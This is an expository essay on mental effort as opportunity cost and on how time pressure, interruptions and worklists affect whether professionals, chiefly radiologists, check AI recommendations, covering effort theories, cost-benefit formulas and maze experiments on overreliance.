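# Mental effort as opportunity cost, and how busy professionals check AI advice

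## Reviewing AI advice when attention is short

Mental effort is both the attention people put into hard thinking and the strain they feel while doing it. Psychologists disagree about why it feels like a burden. One theory links the strain to the value of whatever else the person could do with the same attention. Rival theories treat concentration as burdensome in itself, or point to limits on how much a person can process. The dispute now matters in practice because many people review an AI system's recommendations at work and decide whether to follow them, often in a hurry.

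### A radiologist and her list

A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays and other scans for signs of disease, with an AI program's findings listed beside each scan on her screen. She has more scans waiting, and colleagues occasionally call with questions.

The radiologist is imaginary, but her set-up is ordinary. Eadicicco (2026) reports in a CNN article, *This job has become the ultimate case study*, that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are for radiology, and that doctors still make the diagnoses. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, describe a workstation of this kind at a Singapore hospital. The software tags each suspected finding on a chest X-ray, marks the area with a coloured heat map and gives a probability. The radiologist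 agrees or disagrees with each tag. Accepted findings go into a report template, and she types in anything the software does not look for, such as a catheter. The median X-ray took about half a minute with this system, so she judges the AI's advice in seconds. Without the system the median was two minutes, though the template may account for part of the saving.

She has three options on each scan. She can accept the tags with a click and move on. She can check the evidence behind the recommendation before accepting or rejecting it, by looking closely at the marked patch, comparing it with last year's scan, and reading the patient's history. Or she can ignore the tags and decide without the AI.

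Checking AI advice takes time that the software was supposed to save. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether each detection is true or false. Extra work can also lead radiologists to decide without the AI. One interviewed for *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* said that if the tool needed too many clicks, "I'll forgo using it entirely".

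Checking can also take anywhere from a glance to several minutes, and it is hard to observe. The Singapore radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings on 46.7% of the X-rays, so they did not accept everything. But a click on "agree" leaves the same record whether the radiologist studied the patch or never looked at it.

### When acceptance is a mistake

Accepting a recommendation unchecked is not an error in itself. If the software is right, a radiologist who agrees without looking reaches the right answer with little effort. Overreliance is accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong or inferior, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By this definition, someone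 who accepts everything from a very accurate system may perform well and still not rely on it appropriately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the standard of whether the advice is desirable or helpful, which also covers recommendations that have no single right answer.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting overreliance only when a person reaches the correct answer alone and then drops it for the AI's wrong one. Experimenters can test for this by asking for an answer before they show the advice. Our radiologist sees the tags together with the scan and never records a first answer, so none of her mistakes could count as overreliance under this definition. The wider definition fits her better. Rates of overreliance from studies that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

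Checking AI advice, when it works, helps a reviewer avoid both accepting wrong findings and rejecting correct ones. But it can also lead her to reject a correct finding she would have accepted without checking.

### Three kinds of busy

People call a reviewer "busy" when she faces a deadline, when other tasks compete for her attention, or when unread cases pile up. We have no reason to expect these three conditions to affect checking in the same way.

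Suppose a surgeon needs a radiologist to read a scan within five minutes. The radiologist is under time pressure, meaning that a deadline or timer limits, or seems to limit, the time she has to decide. She can still give the scan her whole attention, but she has to stop sooner, with less evidence than she would like. If nothing else is waiting, she gains nothing by finishing early, so she may as well spend all five minutes checking.

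Concurrent tasks are other tasks that need attention during the review, such as answering the ringing phone. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* cites counts of one interruption every 4 to 12 minutes in business hours, and an average of 72 calls in a 12-hour night shift, or one every ten minutes. Even when a radiologist has no deadline, interruptions draw her attention away from the scan, and she has to return to it each time. This makes the reading take longer, which *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* attributes to poorer memory for the parts of the image already searched, an effect that a deadline does not have. Hospitals can also cut interruptions without cutting the number of scans. *Simple changes to the reporting environment produce a large reduction* (Banziger, McNeil and colleagues, 2022) describes one department that did so.

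Radiologists also face a queue of unread scans. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* states that an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. In the United States, the mean time to interpretation rose from 0.091 days (a little over two hours) in 2014 to 0.193 days (more than four and a half hours) in 2023, according to HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 Saw Increase in Imaging Turnaround Time* (2026). A queue changes what a radiologist could be doing instead of reading the current scan, but it doesn't stop her reading at a fixed moment or pull her eyes off the scan. She can also respond to it without checking less, since she can often choose which scan to open next. *Discretionary Task Ordering* finds, in data on 2.4 million diagnoses, that doctors tend to favour the cases they expect to finish fastest, so a hard scan may wait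 longer.

Real shifts combine these demands. An urgent stroke scan interrupts whatever is on the screen and has to be read quickly, while the rest of the list grows. *Radiologist burnout* counts such cases among the things that have raised radiologists' stress, and defines workload as the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time, which leaves out phone calls. In the broader sense, workload is the total demand on a reviewer from time pressure, concurrent tasks and waiting cases. If we know only that this total was high and that checking fell, we can't tell which part was responsible.

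### What a minute of attention costs

Economists call the effect of the queue the opportunity cost of attention, which is the value of the best other use of the attention a task takes up. If a minute of checking keeps the radiologist from both the next scan and a colleague's question, the opportunity cost is the value of whichever matters more, not the sum of the two, because she could have done only one of them in that minute.

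So a long list does not necessarily mean a high opportunity cost. If two hundred routine scans are waiting, adding another hardly changes the value of the next scan she would open, but adding a suspected stroke raises it a great deal. When her list is empty and her phone is silent, the opportunity cost is low but perhaps not zero, because she could still rest or think about something else.

### Effort felt and effort exerted

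"Effort" is at least as hard to define as "busy". *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* (Hack, Halperin and Wolff, 2026) finds no definition that researchers across fields accept, and no single measure that captures it. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (Maramotti, Parr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings: the resources a task draws on automatically, the engagement a person chooses to bring, and the usually unpleasant feeling that accompanies hard work.

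For the radiologist, the most important distinction is between felt effort and exerted effort. Felt effort is the unpleasant sense of strain that a person reports during mental work. Exerted effort is the attention and control actually put into a task, which researchers infer from performance or from physiological signs such as pupil dilation. The two often rise together, but *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Emotion Regulation* warns that the demands of a task and the experience of it can diverge substantially. At the end of a night shift, a plain scan may feel exhausting even though she puts very little effort into it. A puzzling one may absorb her completely and hardly feel like work. Not all philosophers accept this distinction. Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, are sceptical of any effort that exists apart from the experience.

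The measures have weaknesses. Pupil size also changes with light and emotion, performance does not always match effort, and a self-report depends on how able and willing the person is to give one.

Less checking does not always mean less effort. *Is Attention Really Effort?* revisits a 1973 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who reasoned that time pressure "must be an important determinant of effort", much as running is harder than jogging. A radiologist facing a deadline might therefore exert more effort per second while examining less of each scan.

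Checking draws on cognitive control, the processes that keep thought and action on a goal despite habit and distraction. The usual laboratory illustration is a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green. Reading the word is almost automatic, but naming the ink takes control. *Examining the alignment between subjective effort and objective force production* adopts a definition of control that stresses distraction and strong competing responses, and *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* describes control as steering away from responses that are more automatic but do not help. The tag on the radiologist's screen plausibly works a little like the printed word, because it offers an answer one click away that she has to hold off accepting while she looks for herself. The analogy with the laboratory task may fit a novice better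 than an experienced radiologist, for whom searching an image is itself a habit.

### Speed against accuracy

Hurried decisions tend to be worse, a relation psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) sets out the dominant explanation, in which a person receives unreliable evidence piece by piece, keeps something like a running tally of the odds that one answer is right, and responds when the odds pass a threshold. A lower threshold lets her answer sooner, but the errors in individual pieces of evidence have less time to average out, so a misleading piece is more likely to lead her to the wrong answer.

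Plotted against time, accuracy starts at the level of guessing, climbs, and then flattens out. One common way to describe the curve is

accuracy above chance = A(1 − e^(−b(t − d))), for t greater than d,

where t is the time spent on the decision, d is the minimum time before an informed answer is possible, b is how fast accuracy rises after that, and A is the ceiling.

Moving along the curve means changing only t. Suppose, with invented figures, that the radiologist gets 98 scans in 100 right when she spends a minute on each and 90 when she spends twenty seconds. If she speeds up one morning and drops from 98 to 90, her ability hasn't changed, and she could recover the eight scans by spending another forty seconds on every one. The curve shifts when A, b or d changes. If the phone keeps ringing and she gets only 90 right while still spending a full minute reading each scan, the curve has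 shifted. Spending longer on each scan may make up the loss, but not if the ceiling has fallen.

Someone who saw only the fall from 98 to 90 could not tell these cases apart. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability, because both also depend on how a person trades one for the other. *Learning fast accurate movements requires intact frontostriatal circuits* applies the same logic to movement, counting it as learning when people become both faster and more accurate, but not when they gain one at the expense of the other.

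A shift to a worse curve, like a move along the same curve, may reflect a choice rather than a loss of capacity. *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* treats precision as something that takes effort, which reward can make worthwhile. If so, a radiologist who concentrates less will also land on a worse curve, even though her capacity is intact.

The trade-off also shows why someone with no deadline may still rush when cases are queued. Heitz defines the reward rate in such tasks as the share of correct answers divided by the average time per case, including the wait for the next case. On the invented figures, if the next scan opens at once, twenty-second readings produce 162 right answers an hour and one-minute readings about 59. If each new scan arrives ten minutes after the last report, one-minute readings produce slightly more right answers, 5.3 an hour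 against 5.2. People in laboratory tasks speed up when the next case follows quickly, although some do not, and the adjustment takes practice.

No hospital would score readings this way, because a missed tumour loses only one point. If each wrong answer cancelled twenty right ones, a fast reading would lower the total on average, while a slow one would still raise it, however long the list.

### Why a busy reviewer might check less

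Suppose the radiologist examines fewer of the AI's findings as the list grows and the calls come in. She may be checking less because other work is worth more, because checking is unpleasant in itself, or because her capacity has run out. Few studies have directly tested these explanations with people reviewing AI advice, so much of any answer has to come from laboratory work on other tasks, or from working out what each explanation implies for someone in her position.

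If other work is worth more than checking, her employer can change her behaviour by changing the work waiting for her or how it rewards finished reports. If checking is unpleasant in itself, a shorter list of work may not help much, and the employer has to make checking easier or reward it better. If her capacity has run out, rewards will not restore it, and the employer has to give her fewer calls, fewer scans or fewer findings to check.

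## Effort as the value of what else attention could do

A reviewer might check less because other work is worth more, without deliberately comparing the two. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) proposed that she makes the comparison without noticing and feels the result as mental strain. The four University of Pennsylvania psychologists wanted to explain why some tasks are unpleasant to keep up and why people get worse at them over time.

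Cohen and Saling (2013), in *Maximising utility does not promote survival*, cite an old and extreme case in which people multiplied four-digit numbers continuously over several days. The problems felt harder as they went on, and people did them less well, even though practice should have made them better.

### From shared processes to a feeling

The argument starts from the premise that people use the same few mental processes for many tasks, and that these processes can serve only a few tasks at a time. Holding information in mind, keeping to a goal and resisting distraction all help with mental arithmetic, planning a holiday and following an argument. Someone using them to multiply 4,816 by 7,359 can't also use them to plan her holiday.

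Every use of these processes therefore has an opportunity cost. Kurzban and colleagues suppose that the mind weighs the benefits of continuing a task against its costs, including this one, and that a person feels the result as effort. Holton and Holton, who reject the theory, quote its definition of felt effort as "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing, especially the opportunity cost. On this theory, the multiplication should be easy to stay with if she has nothing better to think about, but should feel like a strain if her phone is on the desk with new messages.

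Because the feeling is unpleasant, she withdraws some of the shared processes from the sum, so she slows down, makes mistakes or stops. If finishing matters enough to her, she carries on anyway. Herbert Simon made a related proposal in 1967, that emotions exist to pull a person's limited capacity for step-by-step thought away from one goal when something more pressing comes up.

Only tasks that need the same processes should compete in this way. Folding laundry can take as long as a page of sums, but most people can plan a holiday while they fold, so they give up little by folding and it feels like little effort. The same reasoning would explain why looking around a crowded street isn't hard work, even though vision keeps a large part of the brain busy. People can't use their visual system for long multiplication, so they give up hardly anything by using it to look around.

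A person can also divide the shared processes between two activities. In the model, this explains why harder tasks feel more effortful. *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, sets out the prediction. Daydreaming is pleasant and always available. An easy memory task leaves room for some of it, but a hard version leaves very little, so a person doing the hard version gives up more daydreaming per minute. Kurzban and colleagues therefore don't need to assume that difficulty is unpleasant in itself.

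The model doesn't cover every kind of tiredness. *Feeling the force* notes that the model separates the fatigue that follows mental effort from fatigue with other causes, such as lack of sleep. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may have both, and a lighter worklist would relieve only the fatigue from mental effort.

### Willpower as a fuel

Kurzban and colleagues proposed their model to replace the idea that willpower is a fuel. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues developed the fuel theory, which holds that self-control uses up a physical resource and leaves a person with less of it for the next task. Psychologists call this ego depletion. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easy task, and then both take the same unrelated test. The fuel theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

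Nobody has convincingly identified a fuel that mental effort uses up. Researchers have often suggested glucose, but Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, point out that glucose levels do not seem related to how well people exercise control. They add that visual processing is among the brain's largest uses of glucose. If glucose were the limit, recognising faces would tire people more than multiplying long numbers.

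The effect itself may also be small or absent. A meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues put the difference between the two groups at 0.62 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Carter and McCullough (2013), in *Is ego depletion too incredible?*, argued that studies finding no effect had often gone unpublished. One correction for the missing studies lowered the estimate to 0.25, and another gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If 0.25 is right, an experimenter would need more than 460 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with 84 under the original estimate.

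These figures are also a problem for the opportunity-cost model. Carter and McCullough thought that psychologists should find out whether depletion exists before looking for a better theory of it. If it doesn't, Kurzban and colleagues have explained something that doesn't happen. But the model also has to account for people getting worse within a single long task, as in the multiplication experiment, and the evidence for that decline doesn't depend on the depletion studies.

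A bonus that restores a flagging person's performance is compatible with both theories. If she is flagging because other things are worth more to her, a bonus should help, a prediction that Agrawal and colleagues draw from cost-benefit models in general. A bonus should not help if she has run out of fuel, but if she is only low on it, she might save what is left and use it when the pay is good. A large bonus that does nothing would count against the opportunity-cost model, provided she cares about the money.

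### The price of a minute

The 2013 model is a verbal one, and it doesn't tell us how large the cost of a minute's attention is. A way of putting a number on it comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. Niv and colleagues (2007) used it in a model of how fast an animal should work. Their central quantity is the average reward rate, R, which is what the agent has lately been gaining per unit of time. The cost of spending time t on something is then

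cost = R × t.

If a rat has been earning four food pellets a minute, it loses two pellets by doing nothing for half a minute. *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy* similarly defines the opportunity cost of time as the reward lost per unit of time by not acting.

The agent can keep R up to date without listing its alternatives. *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning* uses a simple running average,

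new R = (1 − σ) × old R + σ × r,

where r is the latest reward and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old rewards fade. With σ at 0.1 and R at 4, a reward of 10 raises R to 4.6, and no reward lowers it to 3.6.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, used R to work out when an animal should stop and think. It can act at once from habit, using values it has stored from past experience, or it can take time to work out the consequences of each action. Their rule is to deliberate only if

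expected gain from thinking > R × t.

Suppose a driver's usual road home is worth 10 points to her. Another road is worth either 14 or 2, with equal chances, depending on roadworks, and she could work out which by recalling the schedule. If she doesn't think, she takes the usual road, since 10 beats the other road's average of 8. If she thinks, half the time she finds that the other road is worth 14 and gains 4 points by taking it. The rest of the time she stays on the usual road and gains nothing, so thinking is worth 2 points on average. When R is 3 points a minute, thinking is worthwhile if it takes less than 40 seconds. When R is 6, the limit is 20 seconds.

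Now suppose that the other road is worth either 9 or 7. Thinking is worth nothing, however low R is, because no answer could change which road she takes. The value of thinking depends on the chance that it will change her choice and on how much better the new choice would be, so being very unsure about the other road does not by itself give her a reason to think about it.

The rule also explains how habits form. As an animal gains experience, it becomes surer of its stored values, so it gains less from thinking, and eventually the gain falls below R × t. Keramati and colleagues use this to explain the well-known finding that rats that have only recently learned to press a lever for food press less once the food has lost its appeal, while rats with long training tend to keep pressing.

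Their calculation assumes that deliberation gives the agent perfect information. Keramati and colleagues think this is reasonable for most of the experiments they consider, but accept that it can be wrong, for example when the experimenter has just swapped which action is rewarded. If the driver's recollection of the roadworks is right only three times in four, thinking is worth half a point to her instead of two. With R at 3, it is then worthwhile only if it takes less than 10 seconds, so she would think too much if she expected her thinking to be perfect.

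The formula R × t leaves out the idea in Kurzban and colleagues' 2013 model that a task's cost depends on which processes it ties up. The formula assigns a cost to time regardless of how a person spends it. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* applies this time-based cost to someone waiting for a bus, who should give up and take a taxi once the cost of waiting is too high. By this formula, fifteen minutes at a bus stop costs as much as fifteen minutes of long multiplication, so it can't explain why only the multiplication is mentally effortful.

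R is also an average over the past, whereas the next-best use of attention depends on what is available now. If our radiologist has a very productive morning and her list runs empty at noon, the next-best use of her attention is suddenly poor. The 2013 model implies that a leftover task should then stop feeling like a strain. If her mind relies on R, the strain should fade only as the average falls. The difference isn't specific to AI advice, but it matters for any experiment that changes what people earn and then looks for a change in effort.

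Niv and colleagues and Keramati and colleagues also modelled what animals do. A rule about when to deliberate concerns exerted effort. The further claim that people feel the opportunity cost as strain comes from the 2013 model.

### Fatigue and boredom

Agrawal and colleagues accept the general idea that feelings of effort track opportunity costs, but they think it is too loose. In their view, a complete model has to say what the competing activities are and explain why fatigue and boredom grow over time. Their own model has two kinds of competing activity, and in both a person gives up some reward now to make better decisions later. One is thinking over what she already knows, and they link its value to fatigue. The other is trying something new, and they link its value to boredom.

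To see why thinking over old experience has any value, consider a simple learner that adjusts its estimates one step at a time. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard rule for this:

new Q = old Q + α(r + γ × best next Q − old Q).

Q is the learner's estimate of how good an action is in a given place, r is the reward it has just received, α is how fast it learns, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a rat finds food worth 10 after three steps through a maze, with α set to 1 and γ to 0.9. After its first run, the rat values the last step at 10 and the other two at 0, because only the last step led directly to food. A second run raises the middle step to 9, and a third raises the first step to 8.1.

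The rat had all the information it needed after the first run. It could have stopped and replayed the route in its head, from the last step to the first, and reached the same values without walking the maze again. Agrawal and colleagues build on a proposal that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, does this kind of replay. In their model, an animal can't act and replay at the same time, so continuing a task means giving up replay. They propose that fatigue is the feeling that accompanies giving it up. Rest helps because the animal learns during it, so the model doesn't need a fuel that rest refills. A hard task would tire people more than an easy one if it left them more to work through.

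They cite two experiments by Helton and Russell (2015) on the benefits of rest. Participants watched for occasional signals in a vigilance task, which the experimenters interrupted partway through. In the first experiment, people who rested during the interruption did better afterwards than people who kept going. In the second, some participants did a different task during the interruption. The people who rested did best, followed by those who did a verbal matching task, which had the least in common with the vigilance task. Those who kept going did worst.

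That ordering fits the idea that tasks compete only when they use the same processes. It also fits a version of the fuel theory in which different processes have separate supplies, since a break spent on a different task would let the first supply recover. The experiments show that what people do in a break matters, but not whether the break restores something or lets people catch up on learning.

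For boredom, Agrawal and colleagues turn to the problem of when to leave a familiar option for one that might be better. A good learner adds a bonus to the estimated value of each option, to reflect how much it could learn by choosing it. One common formula is

bonus = √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the number of choices so far, nᵢ is how many of them went to option i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bonus for an option grows slowly while the learner neglects it and shrinks when the learner picks it.

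Suppose someone has chosen activity A 95 times and activity B 5 times, and that A earns her 1.1 points each time and B earns her none. The bonus is 0.31 for A and 1.36 for B, so A's total is still higher, at 1.41 to 1.36. If she keeps choosing A, B's total is higher by the 125th choice, at 1.39 to 1.38, although neither activity has changed. Once she tries B, its bonus drops and she goes back to A. Agrawal and colleagues think growing boredom reflects this pull towards the neglected option and leads people to alternate between tasks.

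Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, instead say that boredom occurs when people cannot effectively engage their minds, which suggests a task that demands too little. Both descriptions fit an easy task that someone has done all day. They may differ on a demanding task that she has done a thousand times, which occupies her mind but leaves her little to learn.

The mathematics shows that a learner has to give some weight to replay and to exploration to do well in the long run. It cannot show whether people's feelings follow those values, so calling these quantities "fatigue" and "boredom" is a proposal.

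### What the critics objected to

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2013 paper with thirty commentaries and a response from its authors. Several of the disputes are about what qualifies as an alternative in the model, and whether the feeling of effort or the opportunity cost comes first.

Charney, in *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, thinks that boredom determines opportunity costs, and that Kurzban and colleagues have cause and effect the wrong way round. He imagines a choice between watching the second hand of a clock for three hours and flying a simulated spacecraft for three hours, for the same pay. The opportunity costs are presumably equal, he argues, but everyone would choose the spacecraft because watching a clock is boring in itself. He also describes two friends, Amy, who loves chess and can play for hours without tiring, and Peter, who hates it and usually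 forfeits after ten minutes. Charney's explanation is that Peter would rather be doing almost anything else because chess bores him.

Charney's objection works if felt effort measures only the value of the best alternative, since that value is the same whether the person is watching the clock or flying the spacecraft. But Kurzban and colleagues describe the feeling as the output of a calculation that includes benefits as well as costs. If the fun of flying the spacecraft counts as a benefit, watching the clock should feel like more of a strain. Charney notes that all the benefits in their examples come from outside the task, such as payment, but nothing in the calculation rules out enjoyment. Counting enjoyment, however, means taking Peter's dislike of chess as given and explaining only how that dislike leads to strain and to giving up.

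Charney's strongest example comes from the Second World War, when British air force radar operators had to watch their screens for long periods for signs of surfaced submarines. The work did not seem mentally taxing, yet they could not stay accurate. Psychologists later designed vigilance tasks to reproduce the operators' boredom and fatigue. A supporter of the opportunity-cost model can answer that watching for a rare signal occupies attention while yielding almost nothing from minute to minute, so even daydreaming is a better use of it.

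That answer relies heavily on daydreams. They are the model's explanation for why mental arithmetic is a strain even in an empty room with no phone and no other work. But if a daydream is always available and nobody measures how attractive it is, the model can explain any amount of effort after the fact. An experimenter can test the model by changing the value of a known alternative while keeping the task the same.

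Cohen and Saling ask why anyone should feel effort before an alternative becomes the better option. They compare this to an election, in which a person should put all her resources behind the candidate she thinks best, even as a rival rises in her estimation, and switch only when she comes to prefer the rival. Similarly, she should give her whole mind to the current task until something else becomes the better option. Kurzban and colleagues answer that attention can be divided, so the best arrangement may be a mixture, such as doing sums while daydreaming a little, and that felt effort moves people towards that mixture. Cohen and Saling reply that many alternatives can't be mixed with the current task. They add that, according to the model, even someone who had found the best mixture would keep feeling effort, to no benefit.

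This gap is real but narrower than Cohen and Saling suggest. They agree that people should be ready to switch as soon as another task becomes more valuable, which requires a running estimate of what the alternatives are worth. The model still needs an explanation for why that estimate should be unpleasant before it is time to switch. Perhaps people would stay absorbed in a task too long without a warning, but that is a guess.

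Cohen and Saling also doubt that the alternatives should look better as a task goes on. The 2013 paper suggests that a bias towards exploring protects people from putting too much into a task they have overvalued. Cohen and Saling respond that people could just as easily overvalue the alternatives. The time already spent can't explain the change either, because it should not affect a decision about what to do next. Agrawal and colleagues' exploration bonus provides part of the missing explanation. The bonus rises for a neglected option because the person has learned little about it, whether or not she overvalued her current task.

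People may also be unable to do the calculation in time. Comparing a task with everything else they might be doing would take a while, and it would probably need the same processes whose use they are trying to decide on. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the exact value of new information is usually impossible to compute, so they use approximations such as the bonus formula. R is another approximation, and it takes very little computation because the agent updates only a single number. The less computation an approximation takes, the more often it will be wrong about a particular moment, as with the radiologist whose list has just emptied.

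People also differ in how much the same alternatives affect them. *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy* reports that healthy young adults varied in their sensitivity to the cost of time, and that this sensitivity predicted their scores on an apathy questionnaire. The model allows for such differences. People may value the alternatives differently, and practice may free some of the shared processes for other uses, which could be part of why Amy can play chess for hours. But a researcher needs to measure each person's sensitivity separately from the behaviour she is trying to explain, because otherwise the model will fit almost anyone.

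Kool and Botvinick, in *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013), agree with Kurzban and colleagues that psychologists should explain effort through motivation and value rather than through a resource that runs out. But they find the appeal to opportunity costs problematic and prefer the simpler view that exerting control has a subjective cost of its own. Both views predict that hard thinking will feel costly when people have attractive alternatives. They differ when someone has nothing else worth doing, or even worth daydreaming about. The opportunity-cost model implies that the strain should then almost disappear, while Kool and Botvinick would still expect hard thinking to feel costly.

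## Effort as a cost weighed against the payoff of control

If hard thinking has a cost even when a person has nothing better to do, she needs some way to decide when it is worth the effort. *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) proposes that people concentrate as hard as the expected payoff justifies, after subtracting a cost for the concentration itself. The paper presents this as a theory of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that becomes active in many kinds of demanding task. The theory of how people choose can be right even if the claim about that region is wrong.

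### Payoff minus cost

Control in this theory has a direction and a strength. Someone who sees the word "red" in green ink can direct control at the ink or at the word, and can favour the ink slightly or strongly. Shenhav and colleagues call each combination of direction and strength a control signal, and give every signal a value:

expected value of control = sum over outcomes of (probability × value) − cost of control.

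In symbols,

EVC(s, x) = Σᵢ P(oᵢ | s, x) × V(oᵢ) − C(s),

where s is the signal, x is the current situation, the oᵢ are the possible outcomes, and C(s) is a cost that rises with the strength, or intensity, of the signal. The person picks the signal with the highest value and keeps to it until the situation changes.

The value of an outcome includes what she can do next as well as the immediate reward:

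V(o) = immediate reward + γ × (highest EVC available after o),

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If finishing a report frees the radiologist to read a suspected stroke, the value of finishing includes part of the value of reading the stroke scan.

Shenhav and colleagues assume only that the cost rises with intensity. To see how the formula picks out one intensity, suppose that the radiologist can attend to a scan at any level u between 0 (a glance) and 1 (full concentration). A right answer is worth V points more than a wrong one, her chance of being right rises by e × u, and the cost is k × u². Here k sets the intrinsic effort cost, a cost of exerting control that is present even when nothing else competes for her attention. Her best intensity is then

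u = (V × e) / 2k,

up to the maximum of 1. If V is 10, e is 0.4 and k is 4, she should concentrate at half strength, which gains her 2 points on average and costs her 1. Full concentration would gain her 4 points but also cost her 4. She could read the scan more accurately by trying harder, but it wouldn't be worth it to her.

### Believing that effort will help

In this example, e stands for efficacy, the belief that effort changes the outcome. The original formula has no separate symbol for efficacy but includes it through the probabilities, which differ between a weak and a strong signal only if control makes a difference.

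Efficacy (e) and stakes (V) multiply each other. When e is 0.4, doubling V moves the radiologist from half to full concentration. But if she believes she'll learn nothing by looking longer at a grainy image, e is zero, and no bonus will make her look longer.

Checking can add less accuracy when the advice is already good. If software is right 80% of the time, the radiologist can raise her accuracy by at most 20 percentage points by checking its tags instead of accepting them all. If it is right 95% of the time, she can gain at most 5 points. With V and k as before, her best intensity is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.06 in the second. So the theory implies that she will check a more accurate system less, even if her list is empty and checking is just as tiring. This prediction is derived from the theory rather than measured. It also depends on how accurate she believes the software is,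 so if she overestimates its accuracy, she will check less than she would want to if she knew the truth.

A harder task can lead to more effort or less. Suppose that reading a scan correctly is worth 5 points more to her than accepting the tag unchecked. An easy scan takes one unit of control, a harder one takes two and the hardest takes three, and the cost in points is the square of the number of units. She reads the easy scan at a cost of 1 point and the harder one at a cost of 4, but she doesn't attempt the hardest, which would cost 9. Her effort rises with difficulty until the cost exceeds the 5-point gain, and then drops to zero.

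She also needs a signal that a case needs more control. Shenhav and colleagues list errors, delays and pain as such signals, but give most attention to conflict between competing responses. People usually respond faster to a conflicting colour word if the previous one conflicted too, as though they had already increased their control. Sheth and colleagues (2012), whom they cite, found this effect in patients before surgery on the cingulate region, but not afterwards.

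If the same mechanism works with AI advice, which that study did not test, the radiologist will look harder when a tag contradicts her first impression. She would get no such warning when a tag matches her mistaken first impression.

### Mazes with an AI's suggestions

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar cost-benefit theory on AI advice, though they did not fit the formula above. They supposed that people weigh the costs and benefits of relying on the AI against those of solving the task alone or verifying the AI's answer.

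Across five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

In the first study, 340 people worked on small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50) mazes. Half saw only the exit the AI suggested. The other half also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong. This group could therefore check the AI by following the route, without solving the maze.

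The second study replaced the drawn route with a list of steps, such as "left, left, up, right". The list contained the same information but was harder to use, because people had to trace the steps themselves. The fourth study varied the pay for each correct answer. The table gives the main comparisons. A positive number means more overreliance in the first condition.

| First condition | Second condition | Maze | Difference (95% interval) |
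|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, no route | Small maze, no route | – | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| No route | Drawn route | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No route | Drawn route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No route | Drawn route | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written route | Drawn route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written route | Drawn route | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 1 cent per correct maze | 50 cents per correct maze | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

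These differences appear to be log-odds, not percentage points. On that scale, a difference of 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the drawn route as with it.

The drawn route clearly reduced overreliance only on the large mazes. A cost-benefit theory can explain this, because solving a small maze is about as easy as following the line, so the line saves very little effort. The written route was no better than no route. An explanation seems to help only if it makes checking easier. In the formula, "easier" could mean that a drawn route lowers the cost of control or that it raises what each unit of control achieves, and the experiments don't separate the two.

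The increase in overreliance from small to medium mazes is harder to interpret. Some people may have decided that the medium mazes weren't worth the effort, but others may have tried, failed and fallen back on the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues had six people try the mazes beforehand, then kept small mazes only if all six solved them, and medium and large mazes only if at least one person got them wrong.

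A third, exploratory study made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the route blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The fifth study asked 76 people to choose between 100 credits for a maze with only a suggestion and fewer credits for a maze with both a suggestion and a route. They gave up about 19 credits more (slightly less than 2 cents) for a drawn route than for a written one. They also gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn route on a medium maze than on a small one. So people were willing to pay more for the kind of help that had reduced overreliance in the earlier studies.

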